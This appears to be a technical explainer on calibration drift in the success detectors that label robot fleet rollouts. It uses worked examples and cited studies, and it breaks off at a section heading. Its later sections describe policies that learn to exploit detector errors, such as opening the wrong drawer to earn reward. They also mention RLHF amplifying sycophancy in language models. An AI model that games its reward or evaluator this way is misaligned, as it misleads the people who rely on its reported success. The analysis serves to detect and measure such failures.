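# Success Detector Calibration Drift over Repeated Retraining of Robot Fleets

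## What does a success detector do in a fleet retraining loop, and what is calibration drift?

A success detector is a model or program that judges from sensor data, usually camera images, whether a robot completed its task. In a fleet retraining loop, all the robots run the same policy, the model that chooses their actions. Their attempts go into a shared store, and engineers retrain the policy on that store and send the new version back to the robots. A person or a success detector has to decide which attempts worked. Calibration drift is a change in a learned detector's reliability from one retraining to the next, even though nobody has altered the detector. It can happen because the retrained robots behave differently and produce different scenes for the detector to judge.

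The policies are mostly vision-language-action models (VLAs), which build on a pretrained vision-language model and turn images and a written instruction into movements. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran such a loop on 16 two-armed robots and eight tasks, including restocking groceries and brewing tea. A single policy reached an average success rate of 95%. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) expanded to 96 robots and raised the success rate for packaging phones from 79.2% to 98.3%.

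### One round, with cups and coasters

Suppose ten robots, each at its own table, are told to put the blue cup on the coaster. A round of retraining starts when engineers deploy the current policy and each robot makes ten attempts. The recording of one attempt is called a rollout, so the fleet now has 100 rollouts. The success detector labels each rollout a success or a failure, and the engineers use these labels as a training signal to retrain the policy. The round ends when they deploy the new version to the same ten robots.

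The simplest training signal is a filter that keeps the successful episodes for the policy to imitate. *Learning from Fleet Experience* also copies actions only from successful rollouts, but it uses the last few seconds of each failed rollout to find the successful moments that most resemble them, and gives those moments extra weight in training. The alternative is a reward. Wang and colleagues set it to 1 when an episode ends in success and 0 otherwise. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, subtract one point per time step, with no further penalty at the end of a success and a large one at the end of a failure. A second network then learns to predict how far the robot is from finishing, and the policy learns to prefer actions that do better than predicted. All of these methods depend on one yes-or-no label per episode.

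The detector's verdict can also end the attempt. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, trained a reward model, whose score of a rollout serves as the training signal. In its reinforcement-learning recipe, as described in *CriticHack* (2026), the episode stops as soon as the predicted probability of success passes 0.6. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) used Robometer with a threshold of 0.85, treated the first segment judged successful as the end of the attempt, and discarded the frames after it. It adds that a reward model needs high precision (few failures among the rollouts it labels successful), because false positives push the policy's training in the wrong direction.

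The scene also has to be reset after each attempt, and *AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025) automates that too. The robot runs the policy for a fixed number of steps, a classifier checks the last image, and a second policy resets the scene. If the reset keeps failing, the system calls a person. *AutoEval* ran about 500 attempts a day with around three calls for help. Its output is a success rate, so the detector also supplies the number people use to judge progress. In tasks with several stages, the robot uses the detector's result to decide whether to try again or move on. *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* (Graesser and Xu, 2026) describes this use as central to robot autonomy.

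If one robot leaves its cup hanging over the edge of the coaster and the detector accepts it, the rollout enters the training set as an example to imitate, or earns full reward. The reported success rate also goes up by a point. If the verdict decides when the episode ends, the attempt stops before the robot can nudge the cup into place. A wrongly rejected success mostly wastes a good rollout. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) found a similar asymmetry by corrupting the verdicts in a system that works through a list of commands. An error rate of 10% did no harm, but at higher rates false positives did drastic harm, probably because the system moved on from unfinished commands. The next check usually corrected a false negative. The paper warns that errors from real detectors may do more harm, since real detectors can repeat the same mistake on neighbouring frames.

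None of this strictly needs a learned detector. Operators labelled every episode in the 96-robot study, and Amin and colleagues also relied on human labels for their success rates, so neither result is evidence about detector drift. But a single experiment can produce thousands of rollouts, and *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) describes a growing habit of having a vision-language model label them and treating its answers as ground truth. Those answers need to be checked against audited labels, which come independently from a person, a simulator's internal state or a dedicated sensor.

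### Kinds of detector and what they take in

The simplest detector is a scripted rule. For example, a pressure pad under the coaster could report success whenever it registers the weight of a cup. Changes in lighting would not affect it, but it would also report success for a cup lying on its side. Rules are harder to write for soft objects. *So You Think You Can Scale Up Autonomous Robot Data Collection?* (2024) tried a rule for folded socks based on shape and area, which misclassified about 20% of successes and about 20% of failures. A trained classifier reduced the error to roughly 15%. According to the paper, this difficulty can push researchers towards tasks whose outcomes are easy to detect.

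For a single task, the success detector is usually a small image classifier. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a person guides the robot through the task by remote control and presses a button when it is done. The frames marked by the button press become positive examples, the rest become negative examples, and a small network trains on both for 100 iterations. For some tasks, the training data also included extra examples of likely false positives and false negatives. *PAKT* (2026) uses a separate classifier for each of four assembly tasks and gives a reward when the output exceeds 0.85. These classifiers receive only the current image, not the instruction. They can therefore catch a wrong-object failure, such as placing the red cup when the instruction named the blue one, only if the negative examples include red cups. The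 training frames also come from human remote control, which may not resemble the ways a policy fails.

The detector at the other end is a general vision-language model that is prompted with a question and has not been trained on success labels. *TOPReward* (2026) gives the model the whole video and computes a score partly from the probabilities the model assigns to the answers "yes" and "no". On 279 real episodes, the best version reached an AUROC of 0.965. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

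Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, also posed a yes-or-no question, but first fine-tuned the model on human labels. For robot tasks, they compared two eight-frame clips and counted an episode as a success only if the first clip showed the task undone and the second showed it done, so a cup that was on the coaster from the start did not count. AutoEval used a similar approach, but trained its vision-language model on about 1,000 images of one scene and judged success from the final frame alone.

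Trained reward models are broader. Robometer was trained on over a million recordings across 21 kinds of robot, and estimates progress and success probability for each frame. Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, trained a related judge that reads ten frames from the main camera plus the last frame from any others, and returns one probability for the episode. Limiting its input to final frames lowered AUROC on unfamiliar labs and robots from 0.890 to 0.776. This makes sense because a final frame can show a cup on its coaster without showing that half the coffee spilled on the way. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, give the same reason for moving Google's robot model from snapshots to raw video, which shows spills and slips that happen partway through.

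### Counting the errors in 100 rollouts

Here is an invented but plausible result for the first round of cups.

| | Detector: success | Detector: failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup truly on coaster | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Cup not on coaster | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Total | 62 | 38 | 100 |

The base rate, the share of rollouts that truly succeed, is 60%. The true-positive rate is the share of true successes that the detector labels successful (54 of 60, or 90%). The false-positive rate is the share of true failures that it labels successful (8 of 40, or 20%). Precision is the share of rollouts labelled successful that truly succeeded (54 of 62, or 87%).

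The reported success rate is 62%, close to the true rate of 60%, because the six misses and eight false alarms nearly cancel. Anyone who checked only that rate would think the detector was accurate, but 13% of the rollouts that the policy is about to imitate are failures.

Published work uses several names for these quantities. *RoboLineage* (2026) measures "leakage", the share of expert-rejected rollouts that still enter the training set, which is close to a false-positive rate. Leakage was 16.0% for a vision-language model that judged the video directly. Du and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of the true-positive rate and the share of failures correctly rejected (85% for the cups). Plain accuracy can be misleading when most attempts succeed. If 95 of 100 cups land properly, a program that always answers "success" scores 95%. For this reason, *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation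 Failures?* (2026) takes only episodes already flagged as successes and counts how many of the real failures among them a second detector finds.

### Good ranking, bad calibration

Most learned detectors produce a probability, and a threshold turns it into a label. Calibration is agreement between the stated probability and the observed frequency. If the score is *s* and *Y* = 1 marks a true success, a calibrated detector satisfies

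$$P(Y=1 \mid s=p) = p$$

for every value of *p*. Of all the rollouts that get 0.8, about 80% should turn out to be successes. (Roboticists also use "calibration" for aligning cameras and sensors, which is a separate matter.)

A detector can rank rollouts perfectly and still be miscalibrated. Suppose it gives 0.95 to every properly placed cup and 0.55 to every failure. Every success outranks every failure, so AUROC is 1. But with the threshold at 0.5, the detector accepts all 100 rollouts, and its average score is 0.79 when the true success rate is 0.60. The standard measure of such gaps is expected calibration error, which groups rollouts into bins by score and averages the absolute difference between mean score and actual success rate in each bin, weighted by bin size. Here it is 0.25. Moving the threshold to 0.75 would make every label correct without changing the model, but the probabilities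 would still be wrong.

RoboJev is a milder, real case. On its most familiar robot model, it had an AUROC of 0.993 and a calibration error of 0.032. On unfamiliar labs and robots, AUROC fell to a still respectable 0.890, while calibration error more than quadrupled to 0.148, so ranking got worse along with calibration. The probabilities there were often too low, the opposite of the cup example.

Developers often correct the scores after training. *VLAConf* (2026) uses Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve that maps raw scores to probabilities, and Chen rescales RoboJev's outputs by a constant chosen on validation data. Such corrections depend on the data used to fit them, and Chen warns that RoboJev's correction may not hold elsewhere.

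### Drift, and what causes it

Drift is a change in a detector's error rates or calibration between rounds. A frozen detector, one that engineers leave unchanged while they retrain the policy, can drift as badly as any other, because a false-positive rate does not belong to the detector alone. It is an average over whatever failures the policy happens to produce. Write *a(m)* for the fraction of failures of type *m* that the detector accepts, and *w<sub>k</sub>(m)* for that type's share of all failures in round *k*. Then

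$$\text{FPR}_k = \sum_m w_k(m)\,a(m).$$

Retraining changes the shares even if every *a(m)* stays the same. Suppose 30 of the 40 failures in the table were gross ones, such as dropped cups, and the detector rejected them all. The other ten left the cup hanging over the coaster's edge, and the detector accepted eight of those. By round three the policy has stopped dropping cups but leaves more of them overhanging, so there are now ten gross failures and 30 overhanging cups. The detector still accepts 80% of the overhanging cups, but that is now 24 rollouts, so its false-positive rate has risen from 20% to 60%. If the 60 true successes stay as they were, the reported success rate climbs from 62% to 78% while the true rate is still 60%, and precision drops to 69%.

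In a real fleet, the base rate of success would also change, which would shift the detector's precision even if its error rates stayed fixed. Training on the detector's verdicts would itself favour overhanging cups, because they earn the reward.

Changes in the surroundings can also cause drift. Afternoon sun, a knocked camera or a new set of cups changes the images even if the policy stays the same. Du and colleagues tested detectors with new camera angles and extra objects in the scene, and they note that adapting a detector to new conditions typically takes new annotations and retraining. A camera gets knocked by accident, but the policy changes every round by design. To tell the causes apart, engineers could run the round-one policy again at the round-three tables. If the detector's error rates on those rollouts match the old ones, the new policy is the more likely cause.

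Amin and colleagues use "drift" for changes in the networks they are training, not in the success labels. They restart each round's training from the original pretrained model to avoid this "drift over multiple iterations".

A test before round one therefore estimates the detector's error rates only on the first policy's rollouts, in the proportions that policy produced. In the cup example, the estimated acceptance rate for overhanging cups would rest on ten cases. A failure that the first policy never committed, such as keeping hold of the cup while it touches the coaster, would not be in the test. Liang and colleagues expect that reward models in general will often be used on failures far from their training data, including some that reinforcement learning itself causes. Navasardyan and colleagues concluded from 14 separate datasets that testing a detector on the source it was developed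 on can substantially overstate its reliability. They compared datasets, not rounds of one fleet, so applying their conclusion to round three is an inference, though a fairly safe one.

Engineers can refresh the detector between rounds, either by making a small change such as setting a new threshold or by going as far as full retraining. A new threshold is enough when successes still score higher than failures, as with the scores of 0.95 and 0.55, but it cannot separate an overhanging cup from a well-placed one if both get the same score.

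## How do precision and calibration change when the policy improves?

A better policy usually raises a detector's precision, even when the detector has become worse at catching failures. Precision depends on both how often the policy fails and how well the detector catches those failures, and a better policy fails less often.

### The precision formula

Take *N* rollouts with base rate *p*. Of the *pN* true successes, a detector with true-positive rate *t* accepts *ptN*. Of the (1 − *p*)*N* failures, it accepts (1 − *p*)*fN*, where *f* is its false-positive rate. In the formula for precision, *N* then cancels out:

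$$\text{precision} = \frac{pt}{pt + (1-p)f}$$

For the 100 cups, this gives 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.08), the same 87% as before. The next example uses a better detector, with *t* = 95% and *f* = 5%, and a policy whose success rate rises from 50% to 90%. The table shows counts for 1,000 rollouts in each case. In the last column, the detector's false-positive rate has also risen, to 45%.

| | *p* = 50%, *f* = 5% | *p* = 90%, *f* = 5% | *p* = 90%, *f* = 45% |
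|---|---|---|---|
| True successes accepted | 475 | 855 | 855 |
| True successes rejected | 25 | 45 | 45 |
| Failures accepted | 25 | 5 | 45 |
| Failures rejected | 475 | 95 | 55 |
| Reported success rate | 50% | 86% | 90% |
| Precision | 95% | 99.4% | 95% |
| "Failure" labels that are correct | 95% | 68% | 55% |

If the error rates stay the same, precision rises from 95% to 99.4%. If precision is still 95% at the higher base rate, the false-positive rate must have risen to 45%. Engineers who checked only the accepted rollouts would find 95% of them good both before and after, and might conclude that nothing had changed, although the detector now accepts nearly half of all failures. The reported success rate doesn't reveal the problem either. In the last column it matches the true rate of 90%, while the unchanged detector reports 86% and so looks worse.

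Dividing accepted successes by accepted failures separates the policy's contribution from the detector's:

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{t}{f}$$

Raising the success rate from 50% to 90% multiplies the odds of success by nine, so if *t* stays the same, *f* can also grow ninefold before precision returns to its original level. Precision falls only when *t*/*f* shrinks by a larger factor than the odds of success grow. In the earlier example of the overhanging cups, precision dropped to 69% because the base rate stayed at 60%. If the true success rate had risen to 80%, precision would have been 86%, and almost nobody would have noticed that the detector had become worse.

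Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) saw a similar pattern in *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* when they trained a small VLA on simulated tabletop tasks using only rewards from a frozen reward model. They measured the reward model's errors against the simulator's record of success. Over the first 300 to 350 training updates, the true success rate rose from about 55% to 70%. The false-positive rate rose from about 8% to 30%, yet precision stayed between roughly 85% and 90%. By the formula, the same error rates at the original 55% success rate would have meant a precision of about 80%, so the policy's improvement masked some of the effect of the detector's rising false-positive rate. The policy then stopped improving and eventually got worse, while the false-positive rate remained high and precision began to drop. This was one continuous run of reinforcement learning rather than a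 series of fleet deployments, but the same arithmetic would apply. Precision becomes a concern when the policy plateaus, because the odds of success are no longer growing to offset a rising *f*.

### Why "failure" labels become less reliable

In the middle column of the table, however, 45 of the 140 rollouts that the detector labels as failures are successes, so the share of correct "failure" labels has fallen from 95% to 68%. The detector's error rates haven't changed, but there are now more successes for it to reject by mistake and fewer failures for it to reject correctly.

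This does little harm when the detector is only used to discard failures, apart from wasting some successful rollouts. It matters more when training also uses the failures. For example, if this detector replaced the human labels in *π*0.6*, about a third of the failure penalties would fall on successful attempts when the policy succeeds 90% of the time. Engineers who watch the rejected rollouts to decide what to fix next would also be reviewing attempts that had worked.

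Base rates can move this far in a couple of rounds, and they can fall as well as rise. *F4R* (2026) put a policy through two cycles of deployment and retraining. Success at placing a cup on a coaster went from 60% to 50% and then to 90%, and success at putting fruit in a basket went from 65% to 100% and then to 95%. At 100% success, precision is perfect however bad the detector is, and every "failure" label is wrong. Success rates on the two tasks moved in opposite directions in each cycle, so a single precision figure for the whole fleet could hide poor detector performance on one task.

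Error rates of 5% are optimistic for a general-purpose detector. The best of the 13 detectors that Navasardyan and colleagues tested had a mean balanced accuracy of 0.77. If it erred equally often on successes and failures (*t* = 77%, *f* = 23%), precision at a base rate of 90% would be 97%, but only 27% of the "failure" labels would be correct. The real split is probably less even, because the model whose reasoning they examined tended to predict success when the evidence was ambiguous. That tendency would lead to fewer missed successes and more accepted failures.

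### Correcting scores for a new base rate

Calibration can go wrong even if both error rates hold steady, because a probability of success has the base rate built into it. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a rollout succeeded equal the odds of success in general, multiplied by how much more often successes produce such a recording than failures do. If only the general odds change, from those of base rate *p*<sub>0</sub> to those of *p*<sub>1</sub>, the old score *s* can be converted to a new score *s*′ by adding a constant to its log-odds:

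$$\log\frac{s'}{1-s'} = \log\frac{s}{1-s} + \log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}$$

Suppose a detector is calibrated at a base rate of 50% and gives a rollout a score of 0.5. The recording is then equally typical of successes and failures, so it is no evidence either way. If the policy now succeeds 90% of the time, the score for such a recording should be the new base rate, 0.9. The correction adds log 9, or about 2.2, to the log-odds of every score, so an old 0.8 becomes 0.97 and an old 0.1 becomes 0.5.

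The detector in the table can be used to check the correction. If it gives 0.95 to every rollout it accepts and 0.05 to every rollout it rejects, it is perfectly calibrated at *p* = 50%. At *p* = 90%, the corrected scores are 0.994 and 0.32, which match the precision and the share of rejected rollouts that succeeded. Without the correction, the average score is 0.82, even though 90% of rollouts succeed.

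The formula comes from fields where base rates change often. Tasche (2025), in *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers*, discusses it for credit risk, where a bank may have an estimate of the default rate among its current borrowers without knowing which of them will default. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, write it as a multiplication of odds and apply it to medical classifiers, which are often trained on a more even mix of sick and healthy patients than a clinic sees. In an example in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021), the correction restored near-perfect calibration, and estimated class proportions worked almost as well as the true ones. Unlike the bank, a robot fleet usually gets its estimate of the base rate from the detector itself, so it needs some audited labels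 to get an independent one.

Correcting the scores does not change their order, so whether any labels change depends on the threshold. If engineers correct the scores and leave the threshold at 0.5, the detector will accept every rollout that used to score above 0.1, including more of the failures. Flores and colleagues base the threshold on the relative harm of the two errors. If accepting a failure does nine times as much harm as rejecting a success, the threshold on a calibrated score should be 0.9. That threshold accepts the same rollouts that scored above 0.5 before the correction, so the labels do not change.

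### How a new strategy breaks the correction

The correction assumes that the proportions of successes and failures have changed but that each still looks the way it did before. Statisticians call this label shift. If it holds, *t* and *f* stay fixed at any given threshold on the original scores. Tasche shows that AUROC must also stay the same, so a change beyond sampling noise means the assumption has failed, though an unchanged AUROC does not prove that it holds.

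Suppose the robots learn to push the cup onto the coaster instead of lifting it, and some pushes leave the cup tilted on the coaster's rim. Every tilted cup is a failure, but the detector had no tilted cups in its training data and gives them a score of 0.5. The correction makes this score worse by raising it to 0.9, because the policy's overall success rate has risen so much. It was meant for a policy that produces more of the kinds of success in the detector's training data.

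New strategies of this kind do appear in training. *SimpleVLA-RL* (Li et al., 2026) uses the name "pushcut" for behaviour that emerged during reinforcement learning and was absent from the policy's earlier training. In one task, the policy switched from grasping a can to pushing it.

### Three causes of drift

An improving policy can cause drift by changing the base rate, by succeeding in ways new to the detector, or by failing in ways new to it. All three can happen in the same round, but they affect different metrics and require different fixes.

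If the robots gripped cups more reliably and every type of failure became rarer in the same proportion, only the base rate would change. The detector's error rates would stay the same, precision would rise, and the log-odds correction would fix the scores. A real policy is unlikely to improve so evenly, since retraining tends to eliminate some types of failure and leave others.

In the simulations in *RoboCoEvo* (Qi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), rollouts exposed new types of failure as the policy improved over successive rounds. In every round, an AI agent has to revise the small programs that locate each known type of failure in a failed rollout, and write new ones.

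Successes that look new lower the true-positive rate. Zhang and colleagues had a robot arm place a bowl, and in every demonstration the gripper grasped the bowl from the left. After reinforcement learning, it consistently approached from the right. A classifier trained on the demonstrations might well have rejected those attempts. Precision would barely change. At a base rate of 90% with *f* = 5%, if *t* fell from 95% to 60%, precision would fall only from 99.4% to 99.1%. The reported success rate, however, would be about 55%, so the policy would appear to have become much worse when it had improved.

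The detector in the bowl experiment was a large general-purpose vision-language model, and it rewarded the right-handed successes. If it had rejected them, training would not have reinforced them, and nobody would have learned that the strategy worked. Such missed successes are therefore easy to overlook when the detector also supplies the reward.

Other evidence on missed successes is suggestive but does not isolate the cause. In simulated tasks, Zhang and colleagues trained one reward model on 5,000 rollouts from a policy that succeeded about 45% of the time. It recognised only 70–80% of true successes, and the policy trained on its rewards did not improve. A second reward model recognised about 98% after training on the same number of rollouts, half of them from a policy that succeeded about 70% of the time. Training on a stronger policy's successes evidently helped. But the policy trained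 with the first reward model never got far beyond 50% success, so narrow training data may explain the misses better than any new strategy the policy adopted.

*MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) compared how well vision-language models classified the outcomes of 200 rollouts from each of three policies. Gemini 3.1 correctly classified 63% of one policy's rollouts and 44% of another's. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 scored between 50% and 53% on all three, but it misclassified more than half of one policy's successes as failed grasps. The policies may have produced different mixes of outcomes, which would also affect accuracy, but a model's results on one policy are a poor guide to its results on another.

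Failures that look new, or that used to be rare, raise the false-positive rate. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019) explained that a policy can reach states unlike the classifier's training examples and be labeled successful by mistake, unless the negative examples cover every state it could reach. In a simple example from *RoboReward* (2026), a robot ended its attempt holding a toy monkey above a towel, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave it full marks for placing the toy.

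*When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how a similar failure changes with training. A simulated arm had to put a cube in a tray, and a fixed vision-language model judged the final image from a low front camera. Only attempts that the simulator confirmed as successes entered the training data, so the judge had no influence on the policy. Over 20 runs of five rounds each, success averaged 97.0%, compared with 66.8% without learning. Hovers, in which the gripper still held the cube above the tray floor, fell from 15.9% of attempts to 1.8%. But the judge accepted 50.0% of the remaining hovers, compared with 31.1% without learning.

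The tray's rim explains most of this. When the cube hovers below the rim, the rim can hide the gap beneath the cube. In a separate test, the judge accepted 148 of 160 hovers below the rim and none of 160 above it. Training raised the share of hovers below the rim from 31% to 53%. In the earlier formula, the acceptance rates for high and low hovers could stay much the same while the share of low hovers rose.

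Precision almost certainly did not fall. Accepted hovers dropped from 5.0% of attempts to 0.9% while successes rose. Hovers could have made up a larger share of accepted rollouts only if the judge had started rejecting nearly nine in ten of the successes it used to accept. The judge had become safer to use for filtering training data but worse at catching the failures that remained.

The size of the effect may not carry over to a VLA. The policy was a scripted controller with a few adjustable settings, and it used the same height setting for releasing the cube and for holding on to it. Learning to release the cube lower could therefore lower the hovers too. Refitting the controller to all of its own attempts, including failures, raised the acceptance rate for hovers to 41.4% with no gain in success, so improvement accounts for only part of the increase. Each trained run also left only 4 to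 15 hovers to measure.

Still, there is reason to expect the failures that survive training to be harder to judge on real robots. Navasardyan and colleagues give the example of a peg that stops just short of insertion, and none of their detectors exceeded a balanced accuracy of 0.60 on assembly tasks that depend on such contact. Once a policy has learned to carry the peg to the hole, a larger share of its remaining failures will occur there. If the detector's output is also used for training, the policy can learn to produce whichever failures score well. On the drawer task in *CriticHack*, Robometer's success test classified 89% of wrong-object failures as successes, but only 73% of real successes.

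## Why does training against a detector multiply its mistakes?

Singh and colleagues warn in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* that a policy can reach states where its classifier gives false positives. Training moves the policy towards whatever the classifier scores highly, so the policy produces more of the failures that the classifier accepts and fewer of those that it rejects. The false-positive rate rises further when the classifier's errors follow a pattern that the policy can learn.

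### Random errors and errors with a pattern

In the first round of cups, the detector accepted 54 of 60 successes and 8 of 40 failures. If the next policy imitates the accepted rollouts and reproduces their exact mix of successes and failures, it will succeed 87% of the time (54 of 62). The cause of the eight false positives doesn't affect that rate, but it starts to matter one round later.

If the errors are random, the detector has a 20% chance of accepting any failure, whatever it looks like. Each round then multiplies the odds of success by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, and the success rate goes from 60% to 87% to 97%. But if all eight accepted failures were overhanging cups, as in the earlier example, the policy stops dropping cups after one round and every remaining failure is an overhanging cup. The detector accepts 80% of those, so its false-positive rate rises from 20% to 80%. The next round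 multiplies the odds of success by only 0.9/0.8, which raises the success rate from 87% to 88%. An audit of the first 100 rollouts would have shown the same error rates in both cases.

In reinforcement learning, random errors weaken the training signal. A success earns an average reward of *t* and a failure earns *f*, so the gap shrinks from 1 to *t* − *f*, which is 0.7 for the cups. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analysed this gap for language models. Gupta and Joshi (2026) summarise the result in *Checking the Checkers*, writing that learning slows while the gap is positive, stops when it reaches zero and goes backwards below that. Their survey of 58 language-model studies found that random errors mostly slow training, though they can also lower the final score. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), for example, flipping the verdict on 10% of individual attempts at coding problems lowered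 the score by 3.0 to 4.7 points. That experiment drew new errors each time a problem came up again and, as the paper notes, did not model persistent blind spots.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) trained two small language models on arithmetic with a deliberately faulty checker. Moderate random errors delayed learning but barely changed the final result. When the checker instead accepted any wrong answer close enough to the right one, its false-positive rate rose to nearly 100% within about 50 training steps, and the models stopped improving too early. The researchers then halved the range of accepted wrong answers, keeping only those on one side of the right answer. The checker made fewer mistakes at the start, but the models ended up worse, probably because the rewards pushed them to guess consistently too high or too low.

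So a detector with a low error rate before training can still make many errors once a policy is trained against it. Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a policy can find and reproduce an error matters more than how often the error occurs. But of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen language model, so this conclusion still needs to be tested on robots.

### Opening the wrong drawer

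The best robot evidence comes from *CriticHack*. In its main task, a simulated arm has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The drawer above starts partly open. An attempt counts as a wrong-object failure if the arm pulls the upper drawer more than 20 mm further and opens the middle one less than 54 mm. The outcome labels come from the drawer positions recorded by the simulator.

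Each run trained a diffusion policy, a network that produces movements by cleaning up random noise in several steps, on 5,040 attempts. In some runs, the reward was the success probability that a frozen Robometer gave to the last of eight video frames. Other runs used a frozen RoboReward-8B, a second general-purpose reward model, and control runs used the simulator's measurement of how far the middle drawer had opened. The initial policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. The table gives the changes after training, in percentage points, over the same 512 test conditions.

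| Reward during training | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer, with its published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| Simulator's completion signal | +13.9 | +1.6 |

All five Robometer runs increased both true successes and wrong-object failures. The control's change in wrong-object failures is small enough to be noise. Since the policy, task and algorithm were the same, the reward must have caused the difference. An engineer who tracked only the true success rate would have seen an improvement and missed the additional wrong-object failures.

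The published recipe penalizes the policy for every time step until Robometer's 0.6 success test ends the attempt. On a separate set of drawer attempts, this test accepted 89% of wrong-object failures but only 73% of successes and under 2% of other failures. It also fired earlier on the wrong drawer, at step 236 of 300 on average compared with step 295 for successes, so pulling the wrong drawer was a quicker way to end the penalties.

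This is a little surprising, because Robometer had handled the same kind of mistake well elsewhere. When Liang and colleagues trained a policy on a real robot, RoboReward often gave full marks for picking up the wrong object, and the policy reached 55% success, compared with 85% when trained with Robometer. On the drawers, however, Robometer's score depended on the type of task and hardly at all on which drawer the instruction named, and a policy can easily learn such a regular error. *CriticHack* rescored the same videos with the instruction changed to "open the top drawer", and attempts that had opened the middle drawer still averaged 0.75, against 0.60 for those that had opened the top one. When the instruction was changed to "pick up the cup", all the scores fell to almost zero.

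The behaviour carried over to a physical Franka arm with a matching cabinet. In 120 trials per condition, the initial policy opened the wrong drawer 8.3% of the time, the policies trained on Robometer 24.2%, and the control policies 10.0%. The gap of 14.2 points between the Robometer and control policies has a wide 95% interval, from about 4 to 25, but it excludes zero. All the training took place in simulation, so these trials show that the behaviour persists on hardware, but not that training on real camera images would produce it. It likely would, because Robometer scored the wrong-object failures in the initial policy's real videos far above average.

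### The exponential tilt

*CriticHack* explains the result with a standard model of reinforcement learning. Training maximises the expected reward *r*(*τ*) of a rollout *τ*, minus a penalty for moving away from the initial policy *π*<sub>0</sub>:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(\tau)] - \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

The KL divergence measures how much two distributions of rollouts differ, and a larger *λ* means a weaker penalty. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one rollout to another cannot improve the total. This requires *r*(*τ*) − (1/*λ*) log(*π*(*τ*)/*π*<sub>0</sub>(*τ*)) to be the same for every rollout, and solving for *π* gives

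$$\pi_\lambda(\tau) = \frac{\pi_0(\tau)\, e^{\lambda r(\tau)}}{Z}$$

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. The trained policy produces the same rollouts as the initial one, but with each rollout's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. This reweighting is the exponential tilt, and *λ* is its strength.

For an outcome *c*, such as a wrong-object failure, add up the probabilities of all its rollouts. When *λ* is small, *e<sup>λr</sup>* is close to 1 + *λr*, and the outcome's share changes by a factor of

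$$\frac{p_\lambda(c)}{p_0(c)} \approx 1 + \lambda\left(\bar r_c - \bar r\right)$$

where the first average is the outcome's mean reward and the second is the mean over all rollouts. An outcome grows when its mean reward exceeds that of the rollouts it competes with, which on the drawer task are all the others. A failure does not have to outscore success. It only has to beat the average, and the average is low when most attempts achieve nothing.

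In the drawer data, successes scored 0.64 on average and wrong-object failures 0.61. The overall mean was 0.32, so the other failures, 68.7% of attempts, must have averaged about 0.18. If scores are constant within each class and *λ* = 2, the weights are 0.172 × *e*<sup>1.28</sup> = 0.62 for successes, 0.141 × *e*<sup>1.22</sup> = 0.48 for wrong-object failures and 0.687 × *e*<sup>0.36</sup> = 0.98 for other failures. Dividing each by their sum gives shares of about 30%, 23% and 47%. The measured shares after Robometer training were 27%, 25% and 48%.

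The strength of 2 is a convenient choice, so the match is not proof. *CriticHack* ran a stricter comparison, using the score of every individual attempt and setting the strength from the rise in reward during training. The tilt predicted that wrong-object failures would rise by 7.2 points, but the average rise over eight runs was 10.2 points. The tilt can only reweight behaviour the initial policy already has, and training also creates new behaviour.

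Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived the same condition for language models that agree with a user's false belief. They also show that the shift depends on how common the behaviour is in the initial policy. A mistake that this policy almost never makes adds few extra failures at first, even if the detector scores it highly.

The detector's false-positive rate rises in this calculation even though the detector itself doesn't change, as it did with the overhanging cups. Repeated rounds would make this worse. If each round starts from the previous round's policy and uses the same frozen detector and the same penalty, the exponents add up, so three rounds at strength 2 have the same effect as one round at strength 6. The next table extends the drawer example to repeated rounds, using the acceptance rates from the 0.6 test (73%, 89% and 2%).

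| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True success | 17% | 30% | 42% | 52% |
| Wrong-object failures | 14% | 23% | 31% | 35% |
| Other failures | 69% | 47% | 27% | 13% |
| Reported success | 26% | 43% | 59% | 70% |
| False-positive rate | 17% | 30% | 48% | 66% |
| Precision | 48% | 51% | 53% | 54% |

The false-positive rate almost quadruples while precision rises slightly, so precision masks the change, as it did in the tabletop runs of Zhang and colleagues. These figures are extrapolations, though, because the acceptance rates come from a different drawer layout and *CriticHack* ran no repeated fleet rounds. It trained small policies for two simulated tasks, one continuous run at a time, and did not test VLAs.

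Training less aggressively does not avoid the problem. On a second drawer layout, wrong-object failures were up by 0.7, 2.0, 2.7 and 3.8 points at four successive checkpoints. A policy stopped early has fewer of these failures mainly because it has learned less overall.

### Stacking cubes

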